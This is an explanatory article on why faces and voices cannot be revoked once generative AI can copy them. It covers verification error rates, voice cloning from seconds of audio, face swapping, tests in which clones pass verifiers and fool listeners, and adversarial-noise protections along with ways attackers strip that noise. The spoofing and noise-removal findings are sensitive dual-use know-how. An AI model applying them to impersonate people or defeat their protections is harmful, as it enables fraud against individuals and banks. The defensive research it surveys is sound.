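# Protecting faces, voices and other identifiers that cannot be reset once AI can copy them

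## Why a face or a voice cannot be reset

Biometric recognition is the automated recognition of people from their bodies or behaviour. Each characteristic a system measures is called a *trait*. Traits include faces, voices, fingerprints, iris patterns, and habits such as gait or typing rhythm. Phones unlock with a face or fingerprint, border gates compare travellers with their passports, and some banks recognise customers by voice.

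Faces and voices are convenient identifiers because they stay with their owners, but that permanence becomes a problem once someone else can copy them. A voice is a *non-revocable identifier*, meaning that its owner cannot replace it after it is copied, the way they could replace a leaked password. Lawmakers recognized this problem well before generative AI. The Illinois *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) states in its opening findings that a compromised social security number can be changed, but that after a biometric compromise "the individual has no recourse". The lawmakers had in mind finger scanners in grocery stores and school cafeterias. Since then, models have become able to generate speech, images and video in the likeness of a particular person, so anyone who finds a recording of someone can copy their face or voice.

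### From a recording to a decision

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, describes the steps of a biometric check in its guidance *Biometric recognition*. A camera, microphone or scanner first captures a *sample*, one recording of the trait, such as a photograph or an audio clip. An algorithm then extracts the features that help to tell people apart. In current face and voice systems, that algorithm is usually a neural network, and its output is an *embedding*, a list of numbers, often a few hundred. The network is designed so that embeddings of one person's samples lie close together and those of different people lie further apart.

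When a person enrols, the system stores these numbers alongside the person's account. The stored numbers are the *template*. At the next login the system takes a fresh sample, computes a new embedding and compares it with the template. A common measure for voices is cosine similarity. For a template *a* and a new embedding *b*, it is

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

the product of the two lists, number by number and summed, divided by their lengths. A score of 1 means that the two lists point in exactly the same direction, and a score near 0 means that they have little in common. The operator fixes a threshold in advance. If the score reaches it, the system accepts the claim, and otherwise it refuses.

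The threshold is needed because two samples from the same person never match exactly. Lighting changes, people catch colds, and microphones differ. The result is therefore an estimate of likelihood, and the ICO warns operators not to treat it as fact.

The procedure just described is verification, where the system compares one person with one template to test a claim such as "I am the holder of this account". Identification searches many templates to find out who somebody is. Searching a million templates takes a million comparisons, so even rare errors will turn up.

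### Two error rates, and the attacker they leave out

This kind of system can fail by accepting the wrong person or rejecting the right one. The *false match rate* (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The *false non-match rate* (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between samples from the same person that it wrongly rejects.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 comparisons of people with their own templates and 100,000 comparisons of people with somebody else's. With the threshold at 0.60, 30 of the 1,000 rightful users score too low, so the FNMR is 3%. Ten of the 100,000 mismatched pairs score high enough to pass, so the FMR is 0.01%. If the tester lowers the threshold to 0.50, only 10 rightful users fail and the FNMR drops to 1%, but 200 mismatched pairs pass and the FMR rises to 0.2%. Because the two groups' scores overlap, moving the threshold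 lowers one error rate but raises the other, and lowering both requires a better system.

Real systems can do much better than this invented one. *MINEX III Compliant Submissions*, a list of fingerprint test results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a May 2026 entry from the company Innovatrics. Its FNMR was about 0.28% for a single finger, at an FMR no higher than 1 in 10,000.

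The FMR measures how often a system wrongly matches ordinary people's samples with a stranger's template. None of these people is trying to look or sound like anyone else, so an FMR of 1 in 10,000 does not mean that an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting in. Testers call such a person a zero-effort impostor. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), from the industry body behind many login standards, quotes a note on this from the international vocabulary standard for biometrics. The note says that people used to call these comparisons "impostor trials", but that they do not accurately model how a system behaves with real impostors. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) says that the FMR cannot by itself give enough confidence in who is logging in, because it does not account for active impersonation.

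Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, trained three open-source voice-cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers and tested the cloned speech on a speaker-verification model. They set the model's threshold for a false acceptance rate of 0.01% (this rate is similar to the FMR but counts whole login attempts instead of single comparisons). The model accepted 43.1% of the clones from the weakest cloning system and 82.7% of those from the strongest.

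A threshold strict enough to reject the best clones would also reject many real speakers. Two genuine recordings of one speaker typically scored between 0.6 and 0.8, while the clones averaged between 0.56 and 0.68, depending on the cloning system. The percentages cannot be assumed to hold at any particular bank, because Hong and colleagues trained the verifier themselves and put no detector of synthetic speech in front of it. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) also lists as a limitation that the experiment hardly tested the distortions of a physical channel. The experiment does show that one system can have a very low false acceptance rate and still accept a very high proportion of clones.

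### An identifier, which is different from a secret

A password works because other people do not know it. A name works the other way round: it picks a person out, everybody may know it, and nobody would accept it alone as proof of anything. Faces and voices have always been closer to names. NIST puts it flatly: biometric characteristics "do not constitute secrets". Anyone can photograph a face, lift a fingerprint from an object that its owner touched, or capture an iris with a high-resolution camera. (Partly for this reason, NIST allows biometrics only a limited role in logins.)

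When a secret is stolen, it can usually be cancelled and replaced. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* requires a service to force a password change if there is evidence of compromise, and to be able to invalidate a lost or stolen security device as soon as the owner reports it. A bank cancels a stolen card number and posts a new one. Cryptographic keys come in pairs. The user keeps the private key, which signs a new challenge at each login, and the service keeps only the matching public key, which cannot be used to sign. If a thief gets the private key, the service removes the public key from its list and the user generates a new pair.

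All of these repairs require an endless supply of new values and someone with the power to cancel old ones. People cannot keep replacing a face or a voice, and no authority can cancel one, so thousands of unrelated systems may go on accepting it.

Passwords and biometrics also differ in how they can be stored. A password must match exactly, so a service can store a scrambled version (a salted hash) and compare it with the hash of what the user types. This does not work for biometrics, because each new sample differs slightly from the last, and even a small change produces an entirely different hash. Ordinary biometric systems therefore need the template in readable form when they compare it with a new sample.

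There is still a reasonable case for biometrics. eu-LISA, the agency that runs the European Union's large border and migration databases, argues that biometric identifiers are harder to guess, share, misplace, copy or forge than passwords or ID cards. Most of this still holds. People cannot misplace their faces, and employees cannot share a thumbprint as easily as a PIN. But the claims about copying and forging are out of date, at least for faces and voices.

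A person's voice varies, but she cannot choose a new one and have the old one stop working. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of evidence against the idea of the "voiceprint", a fixed and unique vocal stamp comparable to a fingerprint. A person's voice sounds different each time they speak, depending on mood, age, health, speaking style and the recording equipment, so a match between two recordings is probabilistic evidence of identity. If anything, this variability helps an impostor, because a system has to tolerate enough variation to admit its rightful user on a bad day, and a decent copy can fall within that tolerance. Ageing slowly makes a voice less like an old recording, but an attacker then needs only a newer recording.

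### Template, sample and trait

People speak of "stolen biometrics" as if this were one event. Three different things can be compromised, and the remedies differ.

A thief who breaks into a database may take *templates*, strings of numbers from which the original biometric can sometimes be recovered. The industry long claimed that this was impossible, but *A survey on biometric cryptosystems and cancelable biometrics* (Rathgeb and Uhl, 2011) cited several reconstructions that had proved it wrong. *Biometric vulnerabilities* (2025), by the EU's police agency Europol, reports that simple optimisation algorithms can rebuild an iris or fingerprint image from the stored data. It adds that data stolen from a weak system can be used to attack another, however well the second system guards its own database.

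If the operator of a system deletes an ordinary template and enrols the person again, the new template will be nearly the same as the old one, because it comes from the same finger and the same algorithm. An image rebuilt from the old template will probably match the new one. Some systems protect the template by transforming it before storing it, so that the operator can withdraw one version and issue another. Rathgeb and Uhl wrote that a compromised template means the permanent loss of the person's biometrics, which is true of an unprotected template but too broad as a general rule. Whether or not the template is protected, the person can at most ask the operator to replace it.

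*Samples* leak far more easily, because people publish them. Someone can take down a holiday video but not the copies that strangers have saved, and posting a new photograph does not invalidate the old one. The law does not always treat samples as sensitive, even though AI can use photographs and plain recordings to copy a face or voice. The ICO explains that in UK law a photograph becomes biometric data only after technical processing that allows unique identification. The Illinois General Assembly left photographs out of its definition of a biometric identifier.

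The trait itself is compromised once a model can reproduce it on demand. *De-AntiFake* (2025), a study of defences against voice cloning, describes how a cloning system extracts an embedding, a numerical summary of the voice, from the target's audio. The system then uses the embedding to generate speech in the target's voice, either from written text or by converting another speaker's words. Voice cloning therefore relies on the same kind of summary that machines use to recognise speakers.

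A voice clone can do much more than a leaked recording, which contains only the words the speaker said. Europol notes that replaying a recording is less likely to work when the system prompts for a new phrase at each login. A clone can speak the new phrase. Once someone's voice has been cloned, she cannot replace it. She can have her bank stop accepting it as a credential, but the clone will still imitate her as well as before.

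### Who is deceived, if anyone

A copied voice can fool a machine, as in the verification experiment above, but it can also fool a person. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) distinguishes between a voice used in business as an authentication factor, as when a bank authorises a transfer by voice call, and one used as a "trust signal", as when an employee follows instructions because the caller sounds like the boss. In the second case there is no template, threshold or error rate. In April 2023 a woman in Arizona received a call in what seemed to be her 15-year-old daughter's voice, demanding a ransom of one million dollars. Europol cites the case as a deepfake voice scam. A more secure bank login would not have helped her, because the call relied on her recognising the voice.

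People and automated systems also recognise voices by different cues. According to Europol, a gifted human mimic can convince other people but will generally fail against an automated system, which relies on acoustic cues that mimics cannot reproduce. Synthetic speech threatens both, so a defence that works for one may not work for the other.

Finally, a copy can do harm even when nobody is deceived. A fabricated sexual image degrades the person in it even if it is labeled as fake. If a studio replaces a voice actor with a synthetic copy of their voice, the actor loses the work even if the studio tells every listener. In these cases the complaint is about the use of the likeness, so blocking false logins or warning people who might be deceived does not address it.

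It may be impossible to show that a voice was copied. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026) tested software meant to trace a cloned voice back to a professional actor. The test included 60 voices that a model had designed from prompts, with no actor's recording to copy. One matching system still linked 11.7% of them to a real actor in its database, and another linked 16.7%. With only 60 voices, the margins are wide (5% to 20% for the first system and 3% to 33% for the second). Even so, a voice actor who hears a voice like hers in an advertisement cannot prove copying with a similarity score alone, and a company may end up selling a voice close to hers without ever having used her recordings.

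### How exposed each trait is

Faces are visible in the street and on social media, and Europol reports that a simple paper print can sometimes fool less sophisticated smartphones. Newer systems project infrared dots to build a three-dimensional map of the face, and the Government of Canada (2023) considers a picture from social media unlikely to match that map. This protects the phone but not a relative on a video call, who sees only a flat picture.

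Almost any device with a microphone can record a voice, and a voice, unlike a face, has no depth that a better sensor could check. People who speak for a living or post videos have often published hours of their own speech.

To copy a fingerprint, an attacker usually has to recover a mark from a smooth or non-porous surface and make a replica, unless the owner cooperates or a database leaks. Irises are even harder to collect at a distance, because most systems use close-up near-infrared images and an attacker normally needs access to one. Both traits can still be faked. Members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, have long made dummy fingerprints and have also got past iris and vein scanners, according to heise online's *Europol sheds light on the weaknesses of biometric identification*. After a leak, a person can at least enrol another of their ten fingers or their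 other eye.

Exposing one trait can also expose another. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* describes Foice, an attack that synthesises a person's voice from a single photograph of their face, using the biological correlation between facial structure and vocal characteristics. Someone who has never published a recording of their voice may therefore still have it partly exposed, although the synthesised voice can only be as accurate as the correlation allows.

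## How generative models copy a voice or a face, and what the copies get past

Voice cloning once took hours of a person's speech and a model trained on that person alone. Most recent systems are *zero-shot*, meaning that a single model, trained on a very large number of speakers, can imitate a new person from a short recording without further training. Face synthesis has changed in the same way, from models built for one individual to models that work from a single photograph.

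### From a short clip to new speech

Qwen3-TTS, a text-to-speech model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a typical zero-shot system. The Qwen Team trained it on more than 5 million hours of speech in ten languages, according to its *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026). A tokenizer turns recorded speech into a sequence of discrete codes. One version of the tokenizer uses 12.5 steps per second and sixteen codes per step, one mainly for the content of the speech and fifteen for acoustic detail. A language model learns to predict these codes from text, much as a chatbot predicts the next word, and a decoder turns the codes back into sound.

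To clone a voice, the user supplies a reference clip, which the model can use in two ways. It can reduce the clip to a speaker embedding that influences every audio code it predicts. Or it can take the clip and its transcript and continue as if the same speaker had gone on talking.

The Qwen Team reports that continuation better preserves prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. But *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) found that the embedding gave more accurate prosody on all four collections of speech tested, although continuation copied timbre more closely from clean recordings. In these tests the model spoke a different sentence from the one in the reference clip, as it would for a real user, so it could not reuse the clip's timing.

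The smallest Qwen3-TTS model produces its first sound in 97 milliseconds, fast enough for a live conversation. Voice cloning also works outside dedicated speech software. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes a video generator that gained this ability through one extra layer and a fairly short round of training. In a test with 30 speakers, its clones scored closer to the real voices than those of five specialised cloning systems.

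### How much speech a clone needs

The Qwen Team advertises voice cloning from three seconds of audio, and *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 10 seconds for current zero-shot systems, which is usually shorter than a voicemail greeting.

Poor recordings offer less protection than one might hope. The developers of *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) tested clones made from real noisy and echoing clips. The speaker similarity scores were 76% for the noisy clips and 74% for the echoing ones, against 66% and 63% for Qwen3-TTS. (These figures measure how alike two embeddings are. They do not mean that 76% of the clones would pass a login.)

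Some systems still train on speech from the person being copied. Hong and colleagues list 30 seconds to two minutes of speech and about ten minutes of training for one open-source system, and 10 to 30 minutes of speech and about two hours of training for another. They used 20 minutes of speech per speaker in the verification experiment described earlier, so we cannot infer from their results how often a clone made from three seconds of speech would pass.

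An attacker does not need much expertise either, since anyone can use commercial cloning services and open-source models, as *De-AntiFake* points out.

### Swapping a face and animating a photograph

Face swapping draws one person's face into a picture or video of somebody else. *Safeguarding Facial Identity against Diffusion-based Face Swapping via Cascading Pathway Disruption* (2026) divides the process into detection, extraction and generation. Software finds the faces, a neural network extracts an identity embedding from the face being copied, and a generator draws a new face with that identity and the other person's pose and expression.

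*DiffSwap++* (Bondurant, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) is a swapper of this kind. It blanks out the face in the receiving picture and fills the gap with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The embedding, from a face-recognition network, determines whose face the model draws. Landmarks, which mark points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, guide the placement of the features.

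To see what each input contributed, the researchers trained short-run versions with one input missing. A recogniser matched the complete version's swaps to the right person 78.8% of the time, compared with 0.1% without the identity embedding and 0.3% without the landmarks. So the copied identity enters through the same kind of embedding that face-recognition systems use to compare people.

Animating a photograph combines the appearance of the person in the picture with movement from another source. *Deepfake Forensics Adapter* (2026) calls this face reenactment, which transfers expressions, lip movements or head poses to a person without changing their identity. A speech recording can also drive the movement. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes an earlier system that used speech to predict the movements of a three-dimensional face model,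 and newer diffusion models that generate motion directly from the sound. One system also animates the upper body and hands from a single image. *AudioLift* (2026) presents a method that builds a full talking head from one picture and a speech recording. Its examples include photographs, paintings and anime drawings.

One public photo is enough for a live face swap on a consumer graphics card, according to *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026). Of the two tools they tested, one worked from four reference photos per person and the other used models already trained for particular people. Enthusiasts share such models for public figures. *Proxy Avatar Meets Low-Rank Caching* (2026) notes that person-specific methods can reach high fidelity but require training for each subject.

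More convincing face swaps can take longer to generate. The system by Bondurant and colleagues takes 3.35 seconds per image, which is too slow for a video call. An older face swapper in their comparison takes 0.04 seconds per image, or about 25 images a second, but its results are less convincing.

### What automatic verification accepts

The clearest figures for voices still come from Hong and colleagues, whose verifier accepted between 43% and 83% of clones despite its strict threshold. Older experiments had also found verifiers vulnerable to synthetic speech. *Pop Goes the Verifier* (2026) describes one that used Tacotron 2, an earlier-generation speech synthesiser. One verifier's equal error rate rose from 6.1% with human impostors to 32.6% with synthetic speech. This is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common.

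A clone can also match the wrong person. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* reports that, in tests on professional voice actors, 12% to 19% of clones scored above the threshold for an actor whom nobody had cloned. This matters most when a system searches a whole database, because a clone of one person may bring up another person's name.

These results depend heavily on the verifier. *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026), a study of how well cloning systems represent queer and transgender speakers, scored the same clones with three verification networks. For one cloning system, the first network rated clones of these speakers as significantly closer to the originals than clones of other speakers were to theirs, the second rated them as significantly further away, and the third showed no difference. A bank therefore cannot assume that an acceptance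 rate measured on another verifier applies to its own.

Bondurant and colleagues made 1,000 face swaps and used a recognition network to find the closest match to each among the 1,000 people whose faces they had copied. The network picked the right person 94.7% of the time. They had also used this network to train the swapper, which could have inflated the result, but a second network picked the right person 96.8% of the time.

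They treat this as a proxy for getting past identity verification, but it is an imperfect one. The closest match among 1,000 faces can still be too different from the swap to pass a login threshold. The test also compared flat images in software, so it does not show whether the swaps would fool phones that measure depth with infrared light. It is good evidence that recognition software picks up the copied person's identity in the swaps, but it does not measure what share of them a real login would accept.

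### What people notice

Listening studies test whether people can tell if two recordings come from the same person, and whether they can tell if a recording comes from a human at all. These are different questions that are easy to confuse.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested whether listeners could tell a cloned voice from the speaker's own and whether they could recognize a clip as AI-generated. They used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone the voices of 220 speakers from two recorded responses each. One group of 304 listeners judged whether pairs of clips had the same speaker, without being told that some were artificial. Another 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated.

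In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) asked listeners only whether voices were human. They used the same service, with about four minutes of audio from each of 40 speakers, and recruited 50 listeners per experiment in October 2024.

The largest and most recent study, *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on whether two recordings had the same speaker. The speakers were 100 public figures, although in most trials the listener did not identify the speaker by name. The voice clones came from another commercial system.

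The table gives the share of answers that were "same person" or "human".

| Study and question | Real recordings | Clones |
|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues: same person? (median listener) | 100% | 83% |
| Tang and Groh: same person? | 69% | 59% |
| Barrington and colleagues: human? | 67% | 39% |
| Lavan and colleagues: human? | 62% | 58% |
| Lavan and colleagues: human? (with other AI voices mixed in) | 72% | 70% |

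Tang and Groh stress that listeners took a clone and a real recording for different people in 41% of responses. That figure is less reassuring given that listeners also took two real recordings of one person for different people in 31% of responses, only ten percentage points fewer.

Barrington's listeners were much better than Tang and Groh's at matching real voices, probably because each of Barrington's speakers recorded every clip through the same web application, while Tang and Groh took their clips from different interviews and podcasts. A listener who allows for a bad phone line or a cold will also overlook some of a clone's flaws.

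Listeners in Lavan and colleagues' study could barely tell voice clones from people, while those in Barrington and colleagues' study did somewhat better. Lavan and colleagues used more source audio, but they also removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings and played listeners single sentences read aloud. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately, so the difference between the studies may be due as much to the test material as to the clones.

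Earlier studies, which Barrington and colleagues summarise, put accuracy at 70% to 80%, but on cloning systems that were not state of the art.

Listeners do better when they can compare the clone with the original, which someone answering a phone call cannot do. Baroudi and colleagues played a real clip from a meeting and a clone speaking the same words, and asked which was real. Listeners chose the Qwen3-TTS clone in 27% to 36% of rounds, depending on the cloning method, where guessing would give 50%. They chose clones from each of the other three systems in at most 9% of rounds. There were only three listeners, so these percentages are rough estimates.

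People were worst at recognising AI voices in the situation closest to fraud. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested people on 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, and their average accuracy was below chance. They often mistook AI voices for human ones and human voices for AI. They relied on hesitations, pauses and emotional expression, which speech synthesisers increasingly reproduce.

People are no better at telling synthetic still pictures of faces from real ones. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) first had ChatGPT invent people in the style of real photographs. Their 110 participants recognised about 20% of the synthetic faces as synthetic and 62% of the real ones as real. Because the synthetic faces were invented, this part measures only realism, not how well the model copies a particular person.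 The researchers then tested images of celebrities, whose faces viewers already knew, and concluded that these too were indistinguishable from real photographs.

*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found that 283 people with exceptional face-recognition skills spotted synthetic faces better than 381 ordinary participants. Video may also give viewers more cues. Barrington and colleagues cite an earlier study of fabricated political speeches in which accuracy was consistently 80% or higher.

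### Why a verifier and a listener can disagree

A speaker-verification network has to give similar embeddings to recordings of the same person, whatever the words, mood or room. Its embeddings can therefore leave out much of what makes speech sound natural. Baroudi's listeners said they noticed missing background sounds and breathing, an unnaturally steady pace and flat emotion. A clone can have all these faults and still produce an embedding close to the real speaker's.

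In Baroudi and colleagues' tests on meeting recordings, F5-TTS had the highest automatic score for speaker similarity, 64.7 out of 100, but its clones passed for real in only 1% of rounds. Qwen3-TTS, working from an embedding, scored 43.6, and its clones passed in 36%.

The way developers measure progress may widen this gap. The *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026), like many others, scores its clones by comparing embeddings from a speaker-verification model. Bondurant and colleagues also trained their face swapper to raise its score with a recogniser. Developers who optimise for such scores are in effect making their models better at fooling the kind of network that guards a login, whether or not the results convince people. In Bondurant and colleagues' study, an older swapper, SimSwap, matched the copied person even better than their own when they compared video frames across a range of thresholds,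 although its faces looked implausible.

A copy can also sound or look real without matching the person it copies. Lavan's listeners did not have to identify the speaker, so a clone could pass as human without being close enough to the original to pass a verifier. In the face study, another swapper, DiffSwap, often barely changed the receiving face. Its pictures were more realistic than SimSwap's by a standard measure, but the recogniser matched only 16.9% of them to the right person, compared with 90.3% for SimSwap.

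A more accurate verifier does not necessarily match human judgments more closely. Tang and Groh compared eleven speech models with their listeners. One had an equal error rate of 12% at telling speakers apart, yet it predicted the listeners' judgments as well as models with error rates below 2%. When one of the recordings was synthetic, a high similarity score from any of the eleven models was a weaker sign that listeners would hear the same person. Most of the synthetic recordings were blends of two voices, so this finding is not about clones alone.

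If a bank adds a human to check its voice logins, the human could catch some clones that the software accepts, because the two have different weaknesses. But the human will also accept some clones that the software would have rejected, so the bank gains security only if a caller has to pass both checks.

### What is still harder to copy

Current systems copy the sound of a voice better than its owner's way of speaking. In tests by Baroudi and colleagues, pitch was the weakest area for four of the five setups. The clones' pitch was roughly right for a man or a woman but drifted from the particular speaker's. Emotional speech was also difficult, because a short reference clip contains little of a person's range. Firc and colleagues list several faults in copied faces: flicker, errors where the new face meets the old, drifting identity at extreme head angles, and trouble when something covers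 the face. Developers are working on these faults in current tools.

Fingerprints, irises and vein patterns are harder to copy because an attacker can seldom find usable samples of them online. That protection weakens once a database of them leaks.

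## Preventing a copy from being made

Copying a face or a voice requires a sample of the person and software that can process it, so there are several ways to prevent a copy. People can alter their photographs and recordings before posting them, so that the software fails. Companies that offer cloning can check that the customer has the speaker's permission. Legislators can restrict who may collect biometric data.

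### Noise aimed at the cloning model

Neural networks sometimes react strongly to tiny changes in their input that people hardly notice. Attackers can use this weakness to make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Protective noise uses the same weakness to make a face or voice harder for AI to copy.

Baek, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation*, write the goal as an optimisation problem. For a photograph x, a generator G and a small change δ, the protector looks for the δ that solves

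maximise L(G(x), G(x + δ)), subject to d(x, x + δ) ≤ ε.

L measures how much the fake made from the protected photograph differs from the fake made from the original. The second part keeps the photograph usable by limiting d, which measures how visible the change is, to ε, the most the protector will tolerate. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), for example, lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A program calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect L, adjusts every pixel slightly to raise L, reduces any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats the process.

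For voices, running a whole cloning system at every step is slow and sometimes impossible. Most methods instead change the recording until the speaker embedding that the system extracts from it resembles another person's. AttackVC uses a random speaker of the opposite gender as the target, and AntiFake uses the speaker with the least similar timbre. VoiceGuard adds a model of human hearing to keep the added noise inaudible. *SafeSpeech* (2025) describes a method against attackers who train a model on the victim's recordings. It pushes that model's output towards plain noise.

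*Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026) relies more heavily on the limits of human hearing. A loud sound masks quieter ones close to it in time and pitch, so a program can estimate how much noise the speech will hide at each moment and frequency. Xu's method cuts the noise back to that limit after every step, allowing slightly more where the speech is audible. It takes 1 to 4 seconds per clip, compared with 38 to 58 seconds for AntiFake at its standard setting.

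Methods for protecting faces differ mainly in what they try to spoil. Disrupting, Anti-Forgery and DF-RAP try to ruin the generated picture. NullSwap interferes with how software extracts a person's identity, so the fake may look good but resemble somebody else. PhotoGuard and Mist target diffusion models, and Silencer targets software that makes a portrait talk. Anti-DreamBooth and MetaCloak defend against an attacker who collects four to eight photographs of someone and trains an image generator on them.

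### What is left after someone cleans a voice recording

An attacker who suspects protective noise can try to remove it before cloning. *De-AntiFake* has the most thorough test of this. The researchers cloned voices from unprotected recordings with six models and kept 739 clones that fooled at least one of two speaker verifiers. They then protected the recordings, cleaned them in various ways and cloned the voices again.

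One cleaning tool, AudioPure, adds random noise to drown out the protective pattern, then uses a diffusion model to remove both. This muffles the voice, so researchers added a second stage that uses a transcript to restore detail. The transcript is a useful guide because the protective noise is meant to disguise who is speaking and hardly affects the words.

The table gives the share of clones that the first verifier accepted.

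| Protection | No cleaning | AudioPure | Two-stage cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15% | 40% | 66% |
| AttackVC | 11% | 73% | 75% |
| VoiceGuard | 4% | 66% | 72% |

The first column mostly shows the protector's best case, in which the protector knows the attacker's cloning model. The researchers also tested AntiFake against two models for which they had not computed its noise, and the verifier accepted 43% and 33% of those models' clones before any cleaning. In another test, with one protection and one cloning model, the researchers accounted for the two-stage cleaning when computing the noise, but the second verifier still accepted more than 80% of the clones.

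Xu's newer method resisted simple cleaning operations, such as filtering out some frequencies or lowering the sampling rate, but Xu did not test it against a diffusion cleaner like AudioPure. A verifier rejected 98.8% of the clones made with one cloning model, and still rejected 91.2% after the most damaging of the four operations tested. Simple operations had barely weakened AntiFake's protection either, so these results don't show that Xu's method is sturdier. When the clones came from another model, the same verifier rejected only 66% of them, even without cleaning.

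Xu also tested ElevenLabs, a commercial service whose model the protector cannot inspect, and verifiers rejected 71.5% of the clones on average. AntiFake did better, at 81.8%, but its protected recordings sounded much worse. Software that predicts listeners' ratings on a five-point scale gave them 2.3, against 3.4 for Xu's. Some of these clones might have failed without any protection, since Xu gives no rejection rate for unprotected recordings. An attacker can also keep generating clones and use the best one, so a rejection rate of 70% or 80% provides less protection than it seems to.

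The results for SafeSpeech are more encouraging. It counts a voice as cloned if the clone's similarity to the real speaker is above 0.25. The score was 0.60 without protection and 0.20 with it. Either MP3 compression or DEMUCS, a neural denoiser, was enough to raise the protected score above the threshold, to 0.26 and 0.28 respectively. However, the resulting clones would be of little use to a telephone fraudster because they were hard to understand. A speech recogniser got 94% of the words wrong after MP3 compression and 57% after denoising, compared with 24% for clones made from unprotected speech.

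*RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) independently reached a similar result. It tested several protections against 18 open-source cloning models, and SafeSpeech and a variant of it were the most disruptive for most of the models. Denoising with DEMUCS did not restore the clones to normal quality. Neither study tried the two-stage cleaning from *De-AntiFake*, so it is too early to say that this approach can withstand cleaning.

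Re-recording is another way to damage the noise, for instance by playing a protected file through a loudspeaker and capturing it with a phone. SafeSpeech tested a related case, in which a volunteer read aloud in a quiet room while a loudspeaker played protective noise, and a phone half a metre away recorded both. The noise defeated two of three cloning models at 40 decibels and all three at 50. This suggests that the noise can work through the air, but it doesn't show whether a protected file stays protected when an attacker re-records it. An audience in a quiet room would also hear noise at that volume.

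*SceneGuard* (2025) replaces inaudible noise with audible background sound that suits the scene of the recording, on the grounds that compression and denoising remove inaudible noise too easily. The background sound is harder to separate from the speech. A speech recogniser still got all but 3.6% of the words right. The added sound may be acceptable in a video shot in the street, but an audiobook narrator can hardly sell recordings with background noise.

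### What is left after someone shares a photograph

Websites and phones compress and resize photographs, which removes their protection even without an attacker. Sun, Lan and colleagues protected 100 portraits, compressed them as JPEGs and then halved their size (*Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, 2026). They compared what generators produced from these images with the output from unprotected ones, on a scale where 1 means identical.

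For DF-RAP the score rose from 0.51 to 0.88, so the generator worked almost as if the portraits were unprotected. DF-RAP was designed to survive compression by social networks, and it did withstand compression alone better than other methods, but it failed when the images were also resized. The score rose from 0.47 to 0.70 for Silencer, but only from 0.52 to 0.60 for FaceLock, which uses a face-recognition model to compute its noise and kept most of its effect. *MetaCloak-JPEG* reports that 91.3% of its protection survives JPEG compression, but DF-RAP's result suggests waiting for a test with several operations in a row before relying on that figure.

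The protector also has to guess which model the attacker will use. Baek and colleagues ran seven protections against eight generators and measured how far each fake had moved from the identity of the person in the photograph. They correct for the fact that even an unprotected fake is not a perfect likeness:

R = 1 − (distance of the unprotected fake) / (distance of the protected fake).

A score of 0 means that protection made no difference, and 0.5 means that it doubled the distance. When the researchers used a standard method called PGD to compute noise for the face swapper BlendFace itself, the score was 0.38, an increase in distance of about 60%. When they computed noise for two other generators together, hoping it would carry over, the score on BlendFace was 0.007, an increase of less than 1%.

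Diffusion models are a further problem because their repeated denoising also weakens the protective noise. PGD scored only about 0.04 on two diffusion face swappers, while NullSwap scored 0.21 and 0.56 on the same two without access to the generator. This is likely because the copied identity enters through an embedding, and *ID-Eraser* (2026) points out that modern identity encoders largely ignore small changes to pixels. Spoiling pixels is therefore seldom enough, and a protection has to mislead the encoder.

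### Why noise cannot protect what is already public

All these tests assume that the attacker has only protected samples, which is true for few people. Somebody who starts protecting their recordings today still has old videos online, and friends, employers and broadcasters have posted others. One unprotected clip of a few seconds is enough to defeat the protection. Adding noise to the original file now does not change the copies that others have saved.

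A related problem is that protected files cannot be updated once somebody has downloaded them. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument about Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that alter photographs to mislead face-recognition systems. Fawkes alone had more than 500,000 downloads. The user alters a picture once, and that alteration must mislead every future model, so someone who has scraped the picture can wait for a better model.

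*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) found the same weakness in three tools that protect painters and illustrators from imitation of their style. One of them, Anti-DreamBooth, was originally designed to protect photographs of people. Adding a little random noise to a picture and then enlarging it with standard software removed much of the protection. The developers of another tool, Glaze, responded with a new version that resists these particular attacks. The new version helps with pictures that artists publish from then on, but pictures already in circulation still have the old protection.

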